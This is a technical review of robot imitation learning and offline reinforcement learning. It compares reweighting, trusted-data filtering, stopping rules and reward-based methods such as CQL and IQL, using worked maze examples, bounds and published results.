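Here, a model of the physics takes the place of the reward. That information was missing in Simchowitz and colleagues' example, where the recordings fitted two systems that needed opposite corrections. Often the robot has a model of its own motion but not of its surroundings. Mehta and colleagues then penalize both instability in the robot's own motion and strong reactions to the surroundings. The second penalty makes the robot worse at following a cup that somebody has moved, because it reacts less to the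 cup's position. They also point out that a stable policy may come to rest near a recorded state without finishing the task.

Disturbances of a few centimeters produce recordings within a few centimeters of the usual path. These recordings help with drift, but they don't show what to do when the cup is at the far edge of the table.

### Reweighting uneven data

Sometimes the recordings cover the whole task but contain far too much of one part of it. Seo and colleagues designed a method for this case, DrilDICE, which assumes that every recorded action is right. It imagines an opponent who picks the state distribution d on which the clone does worst, and it trains the clone for that distribution:

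$$\min_\pi\;\max_d\;\sum_s d(s)\,C_\pi(s)\;-\;\alpha\,D(d\,\Vert\,d_D)$$

C_π(s) is the clone's error in state s, and d_D is the distribution of the recordings. D measures how far the opponent's choice departs from the recordings, and α sets the price of doing so. An opponent with no other limits could put nearly all the weight on a single bad state, so DrilDICE also requires that

$$d(s)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}T(s\mid\bar s,\bar a)\,d(\bar s,\bar a)$$

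Under this rule, a state can only be as common as the starting states and the physics allow. For example, the opponent can't emphasize the grasp without also weighting the approach that leads to it. In practice, DrilDICE computes a weight for each recorded pair and then runs ordinary cloning with those weights. It tends to give more weight to pairs that the clone currently gets wrong.

The weights apply only to recorded pairs, all of which contain the expert's action. In the ideal case, where the recordings cover every state the expert reaches and the rule holds exactly, only the expert's own distribution satisfies the rule. The opponent must then choose that distribution, and the reweighting removes the bias from the data.

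The first test, which comes close to this ideal, uses a small gridworld of four rooms and a policy too simple to fit every state. Seo and colleagues raised one room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%. The clone then chose correctly in 26 of that room's 27 states but made mistakes elsewhere. On a scale where random behavior scores 0 and the expert scores 100, the clone scored 88.5 and DrilDICE scored 95.0. A version in which the opponent picks the distribution where the clone does *best* scored 94.2, nearly as high as DrilDICE.

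With simulated walking robots, limited data and neural networks make the rule only approximate, and the opponent's aim matters a great deal. Seo and colleagues built 18 data sets that overrepresented certain states or actions. DrilDICE had the highest average score on 17 of them, while the best-case version did worse than plain cloning on all 18. They also built data sets that favored certain times in the episode:

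| Recordings | Cloning | DrilDICE |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, half the data from near a typical state | 22.9 | 73.7 |
| Walker2d, mostly early steps | 61.5 | 84.3 |
| HalfCheetah, mostly early steps | 72.7 | 77.1 |
| HalfCheetah, mostly late steps | 2.4 | 5.7 |

The last row shows that reweighting fails when the recordings contain almost nothing from the start of an episode, because there is then almost no data to give more weight to.

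The rule contains the initial-state distribution p₀, so in principle DrilDICE could adapt to a known new mix of familiar starting states. However, demonstrations often contain few distinct starting states. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, had only six for Walker2d. They followed the common practice of treating every recorded state as a possible start, which makes p₀ reflect less closely where episodes begin.

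Their method, BE-DROIL, uses a similar worst-case objective, but the opponent changes the physics. They prove that if the probabilities of the next state change by at most ρ′ at every step, the expert's state distribution changes by at most ρ′/(1 − γ), measured in total variation, which runs from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, a change of half a percent per step could therefore move up to half of the distribution. In their tests with altered gravity, joint stiffness and motor strength, BE-DROIL earned higher returns than cloning and an earlier robust method on three simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, its returns fell more than the earlier method's when friction or damping increased.

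### Using a small trusted set

Practitioners often have a few demonstrations from a trusted expert and many from people of unknown skill. *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows why pooling the two sets, the obvious approach, can be worse than using the trusted set alone.

Suppose a task consists of one decision. The expert always takes action A, which succeeds, and everybody else takes B, which fails. With 10 trusted and 90 other demonstrations, a clone of the trusted set always succeeds, but a clone that samples from the pooled data fails 90% of the time. Collecting ten times as many demonstrations of both kinds changes nothing. In Li and colleagues' general bound, pooling leaves an error proportional to

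$$(1-\eta)\,\bigl(J(\pi^*)-J(\beta)\bigr)$$

where η is the trusted share of the data, J is expected return and β is the policy behind the other demonstrations.

Their remedy, ISW-BC, gives every pair in the pooled data the weight

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}=\frac{c(s,a)}{1-c(s,a)}$$

d_E and d_U are the pair's shares of the expert's data and of the pooled data. Estimating these shares separately is hard, so ISW-BC trains a classifier, c, to tell trusted data from pooled data and computes the ratio from its output. In the example, action A makes up all of the trusted data and a tenth of the pool. The ideal classifier output for A is 1/1.1, about 0.91, which gives A a weight of 10. B gets a weight of 0, so the weighted data contain only A.

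Li and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots. The trusted set was a single expert demonstration. The other data consisted of ten more clean expert demonstrations and five in which random actions had replaced the recorded ones. These are the average returns:

| Robot | Trusted set only | Pooled | ISW-BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,759 | 3,259 | 3,075 |
| HalfCheetah | 931 | 5,561 | 9,284 |
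| Hopper | 2,468 | 558 | 2,624 |
| Walker | 1,738 | 518 | 2,859 |
| Average, as a share of the expert's score | 38% | 35% | 69% |

Pooling greatly improved performance on two robots but ruined it on the other two. When the extra data came from the training history of a program that had quickly reached expert level, pooling averaged 92% and ISW-BC 94%, so weighting made little difference.

ISW-BC depends on the classifier's ability to generalize. Suppose a good action appears only in the untrusted data. A classifier that treats every state-action pair separately gives that pair a weight of zero because it isn't in the trusted set. Li and colleagues prove that ISW-BC then reduces to cloning the trusted set. The method can improve on this only if the classifier gives weight to new pairs that resemble trusted ones, and Li and colleagues' guarantee assumes features that make this possible.

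Even a good classifier favors actions that resemble the expert's, which is a drawback when the robot starts somewhere the expert never did. In *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead judge an action by the state it leads to. For example, a careless demonstrator might start with the arm at the far edge of the table, move it to the expert's usual position above the cup, and then drop the cup. The grasp is not worth copying, but the approach shows how to get from an unfamiliar start to a state the expert visited.

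Their method, ILID, trains a classifier on states alone and uses it to find expert-like states in the untrusted data. It keeps the last K actions before each of these states, and then clones the expert's data, D_E, together with the selected data, D_S:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{D_E}\bigl[\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{D_S}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{s\notin D_E\}\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

The indicator in the second term makes the selected actions count only in states the expert did not visit. Without it, the selected actions interfered with the expert's actions, and training became unstable.

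Yue and colleagues also derive a bound for new starts, assuming deterministic physics and extra data that lead from a new start to one of the expert's starts in a single step. Let ε be the probability that an episode begins outside the expert's data, and suppose the extra data cover all these starts. The expected loss is then at most (δ + 1)√ε, where δ is the largest difference in the expert's return between two starts. With ε = 0.25, δ = 5 and a reward of up to 1 at each of 100 steps, the bound is 3. A policy cloned from the expert's data alone could have an expected loss of up to 25, because it might fail at every step in a quarter of the episodes.

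The largest gains came in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze. With one expert demonstration and 1,000 poor ones, ILID scored 72.3 in the smallest maze, compared with 9.9 for ISW-BC and 3.6 for cloning. In the largest maze, the scores were 39.8, 4.8 and 0.2. ILID came first in 20 of 21 tasks.

ILID fails if the untrusted demonstrators never reach a state that the expert visited, because it then cannot distinguish useful actions from useless ones. It also accepts any route back to such a state, even if the route is slow or involves knocking over a glass.

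### Scoring and removing demonstrations

If nobody has singled out a trusted set, a program can try to rank the demonstrations. Keeping those with the highest return would be simple, but it requires rewards. Sojib and colleagues rank them by the movement of the gripper alone. They apply a Fourier transform, which splits a movement into slow and fast oscillations, to the gripper's position x(t) over the T steps of a demonstration. They then add up the power at all frequencies Ω and discard the demonstrations with the highest totals:

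$$W=\sum_{\Omega}\lVert X(\Omega)\rVert^2$$

Discarding half of the demonstrations in this way raised average success from 58% to 74% across eight combinations of task, data set and input type. Selecting by human quality labels gave 72%. The calculation took about ten seconds per data set. Of two methods from 2025, DemInf took five hours and gave 71%, and CUPID took six hours and gave 53%.

Sojib and colleagues attribute this success to smoothness: hesitant, jerky movements add power at high frequencies. But by a standard identity, Parseval's theorem, the total over all frequencies is

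$$\sum_{\Omega}\lVert X(\Omega)\rVert^2=T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x(t)\rVert^2$$

Shuffling the time steps would make a smooth movement jerky but leave the right-hand side unchanged. As defined, the score depends on how long a demonstration lasts and how far the gripper is from the coordinate origin. If the typical distance is the same, a demonstration that takes twice as long scores four times as high. The method may work mainly because unpracticed people take longer, which would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that clones copy slowness.

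In either case, the score relies on an assumption about what good demonstrations look like instead of a reward, so a quick, smooth movement that misses the cup passes the filter. The benefit also depends on the data. In robomimic, filtering changed the success rate from 87% to 85% on the Square task with camera images, but raised it from 31% to 86% on the Can task with exact object positions and demonstrations recorded by laypeople.

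Other recent methods rely on different information, according to Sojib and colleagues' overview:

| Method | Basis of the score | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| DemInf | Statistical dependence between states and actions | Only the recordings |
| SCIZOR | Estimated progress toward finishing the task | Mostly good data |
| CUPID | Estimated effect of a demonstration on the policy's performance | Test runs of a trained policy |
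| Demo-SCORE | Successful and failed runs of a first policy | Test runs with success labels |

CUPID and Demo-SCORE train the final policy by imitation but select its training data using measured performance, so they are not strictly reward-free.

Pan and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair. If some people act optimally more often than others, the pairs typical of the more skilled people are probably good. The method alternates between estimating each person's skill and scoring the pairs until the skill estimates and scores are consistent.

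However, we can't tell from the recordings alone which group is more skilled. If Ann takes action A 80% of the time and Ben takes it 30% of the time, the recordings fit equally well whether A is right and Ann is more skilled, or A is wrong and Ben is. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check a few of the labels, and reverse all the scores if most of those labels are wrong. They used five checks, but one worked about as well.

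The tests of LEOS-IL used artificial data, which mixed the actions of a good policy and a poor one in different proportions for each of six "demonstrators". When the share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90% across demonstrators, the scores identified the good actions almost perfectly. When it ranged only from 5% to 15%, between 43% and 79% of the state-action pairs labeled good were good. A second stage raised this to between 88% and 99.9%, but it requires the policy to act in the environment. If all the demonstrators were equally skilled, knowing who produced a pair would not help in judging its quality.

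### Stopping in unfamiliar situations

When the right action can't be determined, a policy can stop instead. *Learning When to Stop*, from May 2026, presents SeqRejectron, a method for deciding when to stop. It needs ordinary demonstrations from the training environment and recordings of the states an expert visits in the new environment, but not the expert's actions there. The new environment may differ in physics, starting states or both.

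SeqRejectron first finds all candidate policies that match the training demonstrations. One of them controls the robot, and a few others serve as validators. The robot stops as soon as a validator would choose a different action. If the cup was always near the same spot in the demonstrations, "move to the cup" and "move to that spot" are both candidates. When somebody moves the cup, the two policies choose different actions and the robot stops. SeqRejectron uses the recordings from the new environment to help choose validators that will differ from the controlling policy in time, whichever candidate is the expert's policy.

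For deterministic policies, the guarantee is that the robot rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the new environment, the cost it builds up before stopping is at most slightly higher than the expert's cost over the same stretch. Neither bound grows with the horizon if all steps share the same parameters and the total cost of an episode is limited.

The guarantee needs much more data than cloning in an unchanged environment does. With 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, its formula requires about a million recordings from each environment to keep both the stopping rate and the extra cost, as a share of the maximum, below 10%. In Foster and colleagues' setting, 1,000 demonstrations were enough for 1%. The formula's constants are probably loose, but the error also shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings.

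Experiments with a simplified version used 30 training demonstrations and let an expert take over whenever the policy stopped. With a pendulum 40% heavier than in training, the method closed 99.8% of the gap between the clone and the expert, and the policy stopped in only 2.4% of training episodes. With a two-legged walker whose motors had lost 60% of their torque, it closed 51% of the gap. But when the walker was shoved once at the start, the method closed none of the gap, because the later states looked like those in training and did not trigger a stop.

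When the new environment is very different, there is also no useful limit on how often the policy stops. If none of the new starting states appear in the training data, the policy may stop in every episode, so the robot does no harm but never picks up the cup.

### When every demonstrator makes the same mistake

All these methods fail in the same way if every demonstrator, including the trusted ones, makes the same mistake. Suppose they all grip a cup by the rim. This grip may be correct, or the cup may slip from it later, in which case only gripping the handle works. The demonstrators behave identically in both cases. If the cup slips only after the recording ends, the data are identical too, so the methods cannot determine which grip is correct.

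A learner trained only on these data must produce the same policy in both worlds. If that policy grasps the rim with probability p and the handle otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These two probabilities add up to 1, so the policy is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, however many demonstrations the learner is given.

These methods can't correct a mistake that every demonstration shares, such as grasping an object by the rim when another grasp would be better. Disturbing the arm during demonstrations only adds recordings of how to return to the rim. Reweighting changes how much each demonstration counts, but all of them show the same grasp. If the weights come from a trusted set that contains the mistake, demonstrations that repeat it get high weights. Weighting by a quality score doesn't help either, because no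 one demonstrated a better grasp. SeqRejectron doesn't stop the policy from making the mistake, because its guarantee compares the policy with the expert, who makes the same one.

Longer recordings that show the cup slipping would distinguish the two worlds, but they wouldn't help a method that only imitates, because it has no information that slipping is bad. If one demonstrator happened to use the handle, the data would contain the better action without marking it as better. An expert who knows about the handle could identify the better action, as could a label recording whether the cup stayed in the gripper.

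## Why rewards help when learning from the same fixed data

A label that records whether the cup stayed in the gripper is a simple reward. Offline RL can use such labels to choose the better of two recorded grasps. It can do better than cloning because it ranks recorded actions by their results, accounts for outcomes many steps ahead, or can use more varied data. Most experiments mix these advantages, but an experiment in a small maze can separate the first two.

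### Two routes through a maze

A robot starts at A and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal. From A it can go up to a junction, B, or down to a corridor, C. At B, a right turn leads to the goal and a left turn leads into a pit. Corridor C ends at a gate that is open half the time. The data consist of 120 recorded episodes, some of which begin at a side entrance, E, next to B:

| Recorded route | Episodes | Reached the goal |
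|---|---|---|
| From A up to B, then left | 60 | 0 |
| From A down to C, then on to the gate | 40 | 20 |
| From E to B, then right | 20 | 20 |

A clone that samples its actions goes up from A 60% of the time. At B, it turns right 25% of the time, because the data contain 60 left turns and 20 right turns there. Starting from A, it reaches the goal in 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 35% of attempts. The recorded robots that started at A reached the goal in only 20% of attempts, because none turned right at B.

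An offline RL method estimates Q-values by repeating one update for every recorded action:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here s′ is the next state, and the method averages the right-hand side over the recorded outcomes. The maximum covers only actions that were recorded in s′. All values start at zero, and there is no discounting. After the first pass, turning right at B has a value of 1, turning left has 0, and walking on through C has 0.5. The second pass carries these values back to A, where going up now has a value of 1 and going down has 0.5. A robot that follows the resulting policy goes up, turns right and always succeeds, although all 60 recorded robots that went up from A ended in the pit.

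Researchers call this *stitching*. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as combining segments of different recordings into trajectories that the data do not contain. Stitching works only where recordings meet. If the robots from E had crossed B along the opposite wall, a program that treats every position separately would find no link between the two groups. *ASTRO* (2025) notes that rewards cannot propagate from one recording to another when the data consist of disconnected fragments, and its method generates artificial segments to connect them. A neural network can bridge small gaps by giving similar values to similar positions, but it may also link two positions on opposite sides of a thin wall.

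### Filtering, one improvement step and full offline RL

Rewards can also improve cloning without any planning. *Filtered cloning* clones only the episodes with the highest returns. In the maze, all successful episodes from A went through C, so the filtered clone always goes down and succeeds 50% of the time.

Another method takes *one step of policy improvement*. It estimates the advantage of each action under the behavior policy β, and then makes the better actions more likely:

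$$\pi_1(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\bigl(A^{\beta}(s,a)/\eta\bigr)$$

With a small η, the new policy nearly always takes the best recorded action, so at B it turns right. At A, however, the value of going up is based on what the recorded robots did at B, where only 25% turned right. Going down looks better, at 50%, so the new policy never gets to B. A second step would use the values of the improved policy, which turns right at B, so going up would be worth 1. Full offline RL repeats this step until no further improvement is possible.

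| Method | Success from A |
|---|---|
| Cloning | 35% |
| Filtered cloning | 50% |
| One improvement step | 50% |
| Full offline RL | 100% |

Ranking actions by their recorded results accounts for the 15-point gain over cloning, and looking further ahead accounts for the other 50 points. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) likewise describes the stitching ability of one-step methods as limited. It adds that several recent supervised methods can also stitch, so stitching doesn't require the update above.

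Filtering and one improvement step score the same here, but filtering keeps every success, including those that came from luck. Suppose 90 robots jump over a gap, which works a third of the time, and 10 take a bridge, which always works. The filter keeps the 30 successful jumps and all 10 bridge crossings, so a clone trained on them jumps 75% of the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts. One improvement step compares the average results of the two actions, and the resulting policy always takes the bridge.

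### Keeping the policy near the data

The maximum in the update creates a new problem, because it favors actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose one more robot went through a hatch at A and reached the goal. The hatch works only one time in ten, but its recorded success rate is 100%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the hatch's estimated value is 1 and the upward route's is 0.99, so the learned policy takes the hatch and fails 90% of the time. With 20 such actions, each tried once, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

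Pessimism corrects this by subtracting a penalty that shrinks with the number of recordings, n. A penalty of 0.5/√n lowers the value of the hatch to 0.5. The upward route has 60 recordings at A and 20 at B, so it keeps a value of about 0.81 and the policy chooses it. However, the policy will also avoid a good action that the data barely cover. If no recording shows the handle grasp, for example, a pessimistic policy will keep gripping the cup by the rim.

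Counting works only when states repeat exactly. A neural network's estimates for actions missing from the data may be far too high, and later updates spread these errors to other states. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups the usual remedies into three designs, each with a well-known example.

TD3+BC adds a cloning term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. As *Expert or not?* (2025) writes it, the policy maximizes the average over the data of

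$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\bigl(\pi(s)-a\bigr)^2$$

A larger λ gives more weight to the estimated value, and λ = 0 gives ordinary cloning.

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) changes the value estimates instead. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), which compares mice with learning programs, gives its training loss in essentially this form:

$$\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr)+\text{error in the Q-value update}$$

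Minimizing this loss lowers the Q-values of actions the current policy would choose and raises the Q-values of actions in the data, D. The adjustments cancel where the policy would choose the same actions as the data, so mainly actions missing from the data lose value.

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. It estimates the value of a state, V(s), from the Q-values of the recorded actions, but gives more weight to the high ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who build on IQL in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, write the loss for a difference u = Q(s, a) − V(s) as

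$$L(u)=\begin{cases}\omega\,u^2 & \text{if } u\ge 0\\ (1-\omega)\,u^2 & \text{if } u<0\end{cases}$$

At B, a quarter of the recorded actions are worth 1 and the rest 0. With ω = 0.5, V(B) is the average of these values, 0.25, the same as in one improvement step. It rises to 0.44 with ω = 0.7 and to 0.75 with ω = 0.9. Going down from A is worth 0.5, so IQL ranks the better route, through B, higher with ω = 0.9 but not with ω = 0.7. IQL then clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage.

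### States where the exact action matters

Value estimates also show where precision is unnecessary. An arm can approach a cup from many directions, but it has to close its gripper in the right place. A robot can cross a wide tunnel along many lines, but a narrow doorway leaves little choice. Kumar and colleagues call states like the doorway *critical*. In a non-critical state, a large set of actions is almost as good as the best one:

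$$\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a')-Q^*(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{H}$$

Q\* is the Q-value under optimal play from then on. With ε = 0.1 and a horizon of 100, each of these actions lowers the expected return by at most 0.001, so a hundred of them lower it by at most 0.1. On a path along a cliff, by contrast, every state is critical.

Behavioral cloning is trained to match the demonstrator's choice in every state, so it repeats bad choices in proportion to how often the demonstrator made them. When many actions are good, a method that estimates their values needs to find only one of them. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for tasks with about one critical state per episode, the worst-case loss of a certain offline RL method is no larger than that of cloning, even on near-expert data.

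However, two of the theorem's assumptions are nearly incompatible. The data must contain every action in every state, so that the method can compare the actions. The theorem also limits C\*, the concentrability coefficient, to at most 1 + 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps. With that limit, on average less than one step in the whole data set shows an action the optimal policy never takes. The intuition about critical states is sound, but the theorem adds little support for it.

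### Guarantees for cloning and offline RL

Kumar and colleagues' main theorems cover tasks with S states in which the return is at most 1, as with success or failure. Without logarithmic factors, the loss compared with the optimal policy is at most about

$$\text{Cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N}\qquad\qquad \text{Offline RL:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{N}}+\frac{C^*SH}{N}$$

The first term for cloning bounds how much worse the demonstrator is than the optimal policy, and more data does not reduce it. The second term covers states that are missing from the recordings by chance, as in Rajaraman and colleagues' analysis.

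The offline RL bound applies to a pessimistic method that subtracts a penalty b(s, a) from each reward. The penalties are large enough that the method almost never overestimates its own policy. Its estimate for the optimal policy can be too low, but only because of the penalties on the optimal policy's own path. Apart from small terms, this gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2H\sum_{s,a}d^*(s,a)\,b(s,a)$$

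where d\*(s, a) is again the share of time that the optimal policy spends on a pair. Penalties elsewhere do not enter the sum, so recorded failures do little harm as long as the data also cover one good path. By the definition of C\*, a pair on that path appears at least about N · d\*(s, a)/C\* times. The penalties therefore shrink as N grows, and a larger C\* raises the bound only gradually.

With 100 states, a horizon of 100 and a million recorded steps, the bounds are:

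| C\* | Cloning | Offline RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.002 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 450 | 0.42 |

Cloning has the better guarantee when the data match the optimal policy exactly. Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline method can then improve on SH/N in the worst case, because rewards give no information about states missing from the data. Above a C\* of about 1.002, offline RL has the better guarantee. Above 1.02, the bound for cloning exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so it is uninformative.

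Filtering out bad episodes can lower C\*. But if the filter keeps only a tenth of the data, the second term for cloning becomes ten times as large.

### Problems with comparing the bounds

An upper bound limits how bad a method can be, so cloning can have a higher bound without performing worse. Suppose a demonstrator takes a wrong turn in 1% of steps, which makes C\* about 1.01. The first term for cloning is then about 0.5, whether the wrong turns happen in a wide tunnel, where they do no harm, or beside a cliff, where they end the episode.

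The comparison is especially misleading when only the starting states have changed. In the earlier example with C\* = 10, the first term of the bound for cloning is 450, but the gap it bounds is zero because the demonstrator's actions are still optimal. The remaining errors come only from limited data, and by the ratio bound for familiar starts they grow at most tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, which is below the 0.42 for offline RL. Kumar and colleagues advise that offline RL can be preferable on expert data when the starting states change, but this advice does not follow from their theorems.

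Their result for noisy data has a different problem. It assumes that the data cover the optimal policy's path well: every pair with d\*(s, a) of at least b/H must make up at least a share b of the data. The loss of offline RL is then at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}}+\frac{H}{bN}+\sqrt{b}+\frac{C^*S}{N}$$

Setting b = √H/N makes the second term √H. Kumar and colleagues compare this with linear growth in H for cloning, and conclude that in long tasks, offline RL on noisy data can outperform cloning on the same amount of expert data. But the return in this setting is at most 1. With a horizon of 100, the second term alone is 10, and more data does not reduce it because N cancels out. The √H result therefore gives no information about the actual loss.

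Other values of b can bring the formula below 1, but the proof also produces a term Sb that is missing from the stated result. For any b, Sb + H/(bN) is at least 2√(SH/N). This is larger than cloning's bound on expert data, SH/N, whenever cloning's bound is informative, meaning below 1. In those cases, the bound as proved for offline RL on noisy data is never better than cloning's.

The idea may still be right, since noisy data can cover situations that an expert rarely meets. In the earlier example, the cup slides in 2% of an expert's attempts, so 50 demonstrations have a 36% chance of containing no sliding cup. If a noisy demonstrator makes the cup slide in 20% of attempts, that chance falls to about 0.001%. A clone would benefit from the extra recoveries, but it would also copy the clumsy movements that made the cup slide. With rewards, a learner can copy the recoveries and avoid those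 movements.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that several improvement steps beat a single one if each step produces a large enough gain. They say the advantage can grow in proportion to H, but this again cannot happen when returns are at most 1. The maze supports the weaker conclusion that a second step can find a route that the first missed.

### Kumar and colleagues' experiments

The first tests used 10-by-10 grids with walls and lava. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and each move had a 10% chance of going in a different direction from the one chosen. One grid had a single critical state along the way, another had three, and in the third every state was critical. Behavioral cloning did best when the data was optimal and the starting states were unchanged.

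When the data came from the optimal policy but the starting states differed, two offline RL methods did much better than cloning. One improvement step also helped, though it did not beat full offline RL. Every recorded action was already optimal, so rewards could not have helped by identifying better ones. A possible explanation is that a grid often has several equally short routes, and pessimism favors the ones the data cover well.

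In the grid with three critical states, Kumar and colleagues then added increasing amounts of data from a random policy. Offline RL did much better than every form of cloning on these mixtures, and taking several policy improvement steps worked better than taking one. This is the clearest support for the mechanism illustrated by the maze example, because all the methods learned from the same data.

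The larger tests compared cloning with CQL, which was introduced in 2020. In AntMaze, the maze task with a four-legged robot, a hand-written program supplied 500,000 recorded steps. One data set contained only walks from the start used in the tests. The other contained walks to the same goal from random places:

| Maze and training starts | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, test start only | 53.2% | 20.8% | 55.9% |
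| Medium, diverse starts | 55.2% | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| Large, test start only | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Large, diverse starts | 1.3% | 0.0% | 5.1% |

Tuned CQL appeared to gain more than cloning from wider data. This is uncertain because each result comes from three training runs, and the 12-point lead in the second row is less than twice the spread of about 7 points for each method. The experiment does not show how either method copes with starts missing from the data, because the test start was the same in every row.

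Tuning mattered more than the choice between cloning and CQL. In the second row, tuning raised CQL's success rate by 48 points with the same data and rewards. The researchers tuned CQL without test runs by watching its Q-values during training. They took a steady fall as a sign of overfitting and stable values as a sign that the network was not learning enough, and adjusted the training accordingly. For cloning, they reported the best result found during training, an advantage CQL did not have.

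The most striking results come from tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp an object inside. In two of the tasks, it first had to clear an obstruction. Each data set had 5,000 episodes, and the expert data contained only successes. For the noisy-expert data, the researchers added noise to the arm's control program, which lowered its success rate with the drawers to 40–50%.

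| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy-expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an object first | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

CQL scored 9 to 32 points higher than cloning when both were trained on the same expert data. Every episode in that data succeeded, so the rewards distinguished actions only by how soon success followed. Training CQL on noisy-expert data instead added another 41 to 62 points, so the broader data helped more than the change of method.

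Kumar and colleagues did not report how cloning performed on the noisy data, so we can't tell how much of the second gain required rewards. Some of it may not have required them. Sriraman and colleagues trained language models to solve arithmetic problems step by step and found that a small amount of noise sometimes made cloning learn faster or better, while heavy noise ruined it.

The programs that produced the AntMaze and drawer data also differ from human demonstrators. Park and Levine report that earlier scripted policies tend to push commands to their limits or spread them too evenly, and that they vary their movements mainly with random noise. People's movements are smoother, and each one depends more on what came before. On Kumar and colleagues' human demonstrations with a simulated hand, tuned CQL did better than cloning at hammering a nail (78.1% against 71.0%) but worse at opening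 a door (79.1% against 86.3%). The methods were nearly level at twirling a pen, and both failed completely at moving a ball. CQL's lack of a consistent advantage on these tasks is closer to the robomimic results, where cloning beat CQL.

For seven Atari games, the noisy-expert data were an equal mix of recordings from early and late in another program's training. CQL beat the method that takes one improvement step in five of the games, often by a wide margin, such as 125 to 23 in Seaquest. The one-step method did better in Pong and Q\*bert. It had one advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had tuned it using test runs in the games. Looking many steps ahead therefore seems to have helped in most of these games, although the two methods also differ in how they train their networks.

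### Cloning and offline RL by noise level

More recent experiments agree that the advantage of offline RL depends on the quality of the data. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) built artificial control tasks with known optimal policies for *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*. To create noisy data, they blended the optimal action with the output of a second, randomly generated policy. The noise level is the largest share that this second policy could have, and the actual share varied at random from step to step. These are the scores in the simplest task, where 1 means a perfect match with the optimal actions:

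| Noise level | Demonstrator | Cloning | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 0.25 | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| 0.5 | 0.901 | 0.902 | 0.938 |
| 1.0 | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.912 |

The differences are larger than they look, because a policy that always outputs the same middling action can score 0.75. At the highest noise level, IQL covers 65% of the distance from 0.75 to a perfect score, and cloning covers 36%.

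This kind of noise is especially harmful to cloning because, in any given state, the second policy always shifts the recorded actions in the same direction. IQL can give more weight to the steps where the shift happened to be small, because those steps earned higher rewards.

The reward in Pleiss and colleagues' tasks measures how close each action is to the optimal one, so a learner can succeed by picking the action with the best immediate reward in every state. They see the result as evidence of stitching, but it is better evidence that the learner can rank actions than that it can plan ahead. When the optimal policy was very complex, cloning and IQL scored about the same at every noise level, and both did worse than the demonstrator.

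Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained single policies to control 16 simulated walking robots in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*. The data came from programs that had learned to walk by trial and error. "Replay" data cover their whole training history, and the last two data sets take 70% of their steps from its early, clumsy phase. The scores are average returns:

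| Data | Cloning | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, forward | 63.3 | 63.4 |
| Expert, backward | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Replay, forward | 49.7 | 54.6 |
| Replay, backward | 42.9 | 51.9 |
| 70% suboptimal, forward | 30.5 | 36.6 |
| 70% suboptimal, backward | 41.4 | 38.7 |

The methods tied on expert data, and IQL did clearly better on replay data. On the mostly suboptimal data, each method did better once, by about two standard errors. Poor data alone therefore do not guarantee that offline RL will do better.

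In *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shen and Sloth (2025) compared TD3+BC with cloning on even worse data. Half of the recordings for their simulated drawer-opening task came from a random policy. TD3+BC still learned to open the drawer, while cloning failed. The comparison covers only one task.

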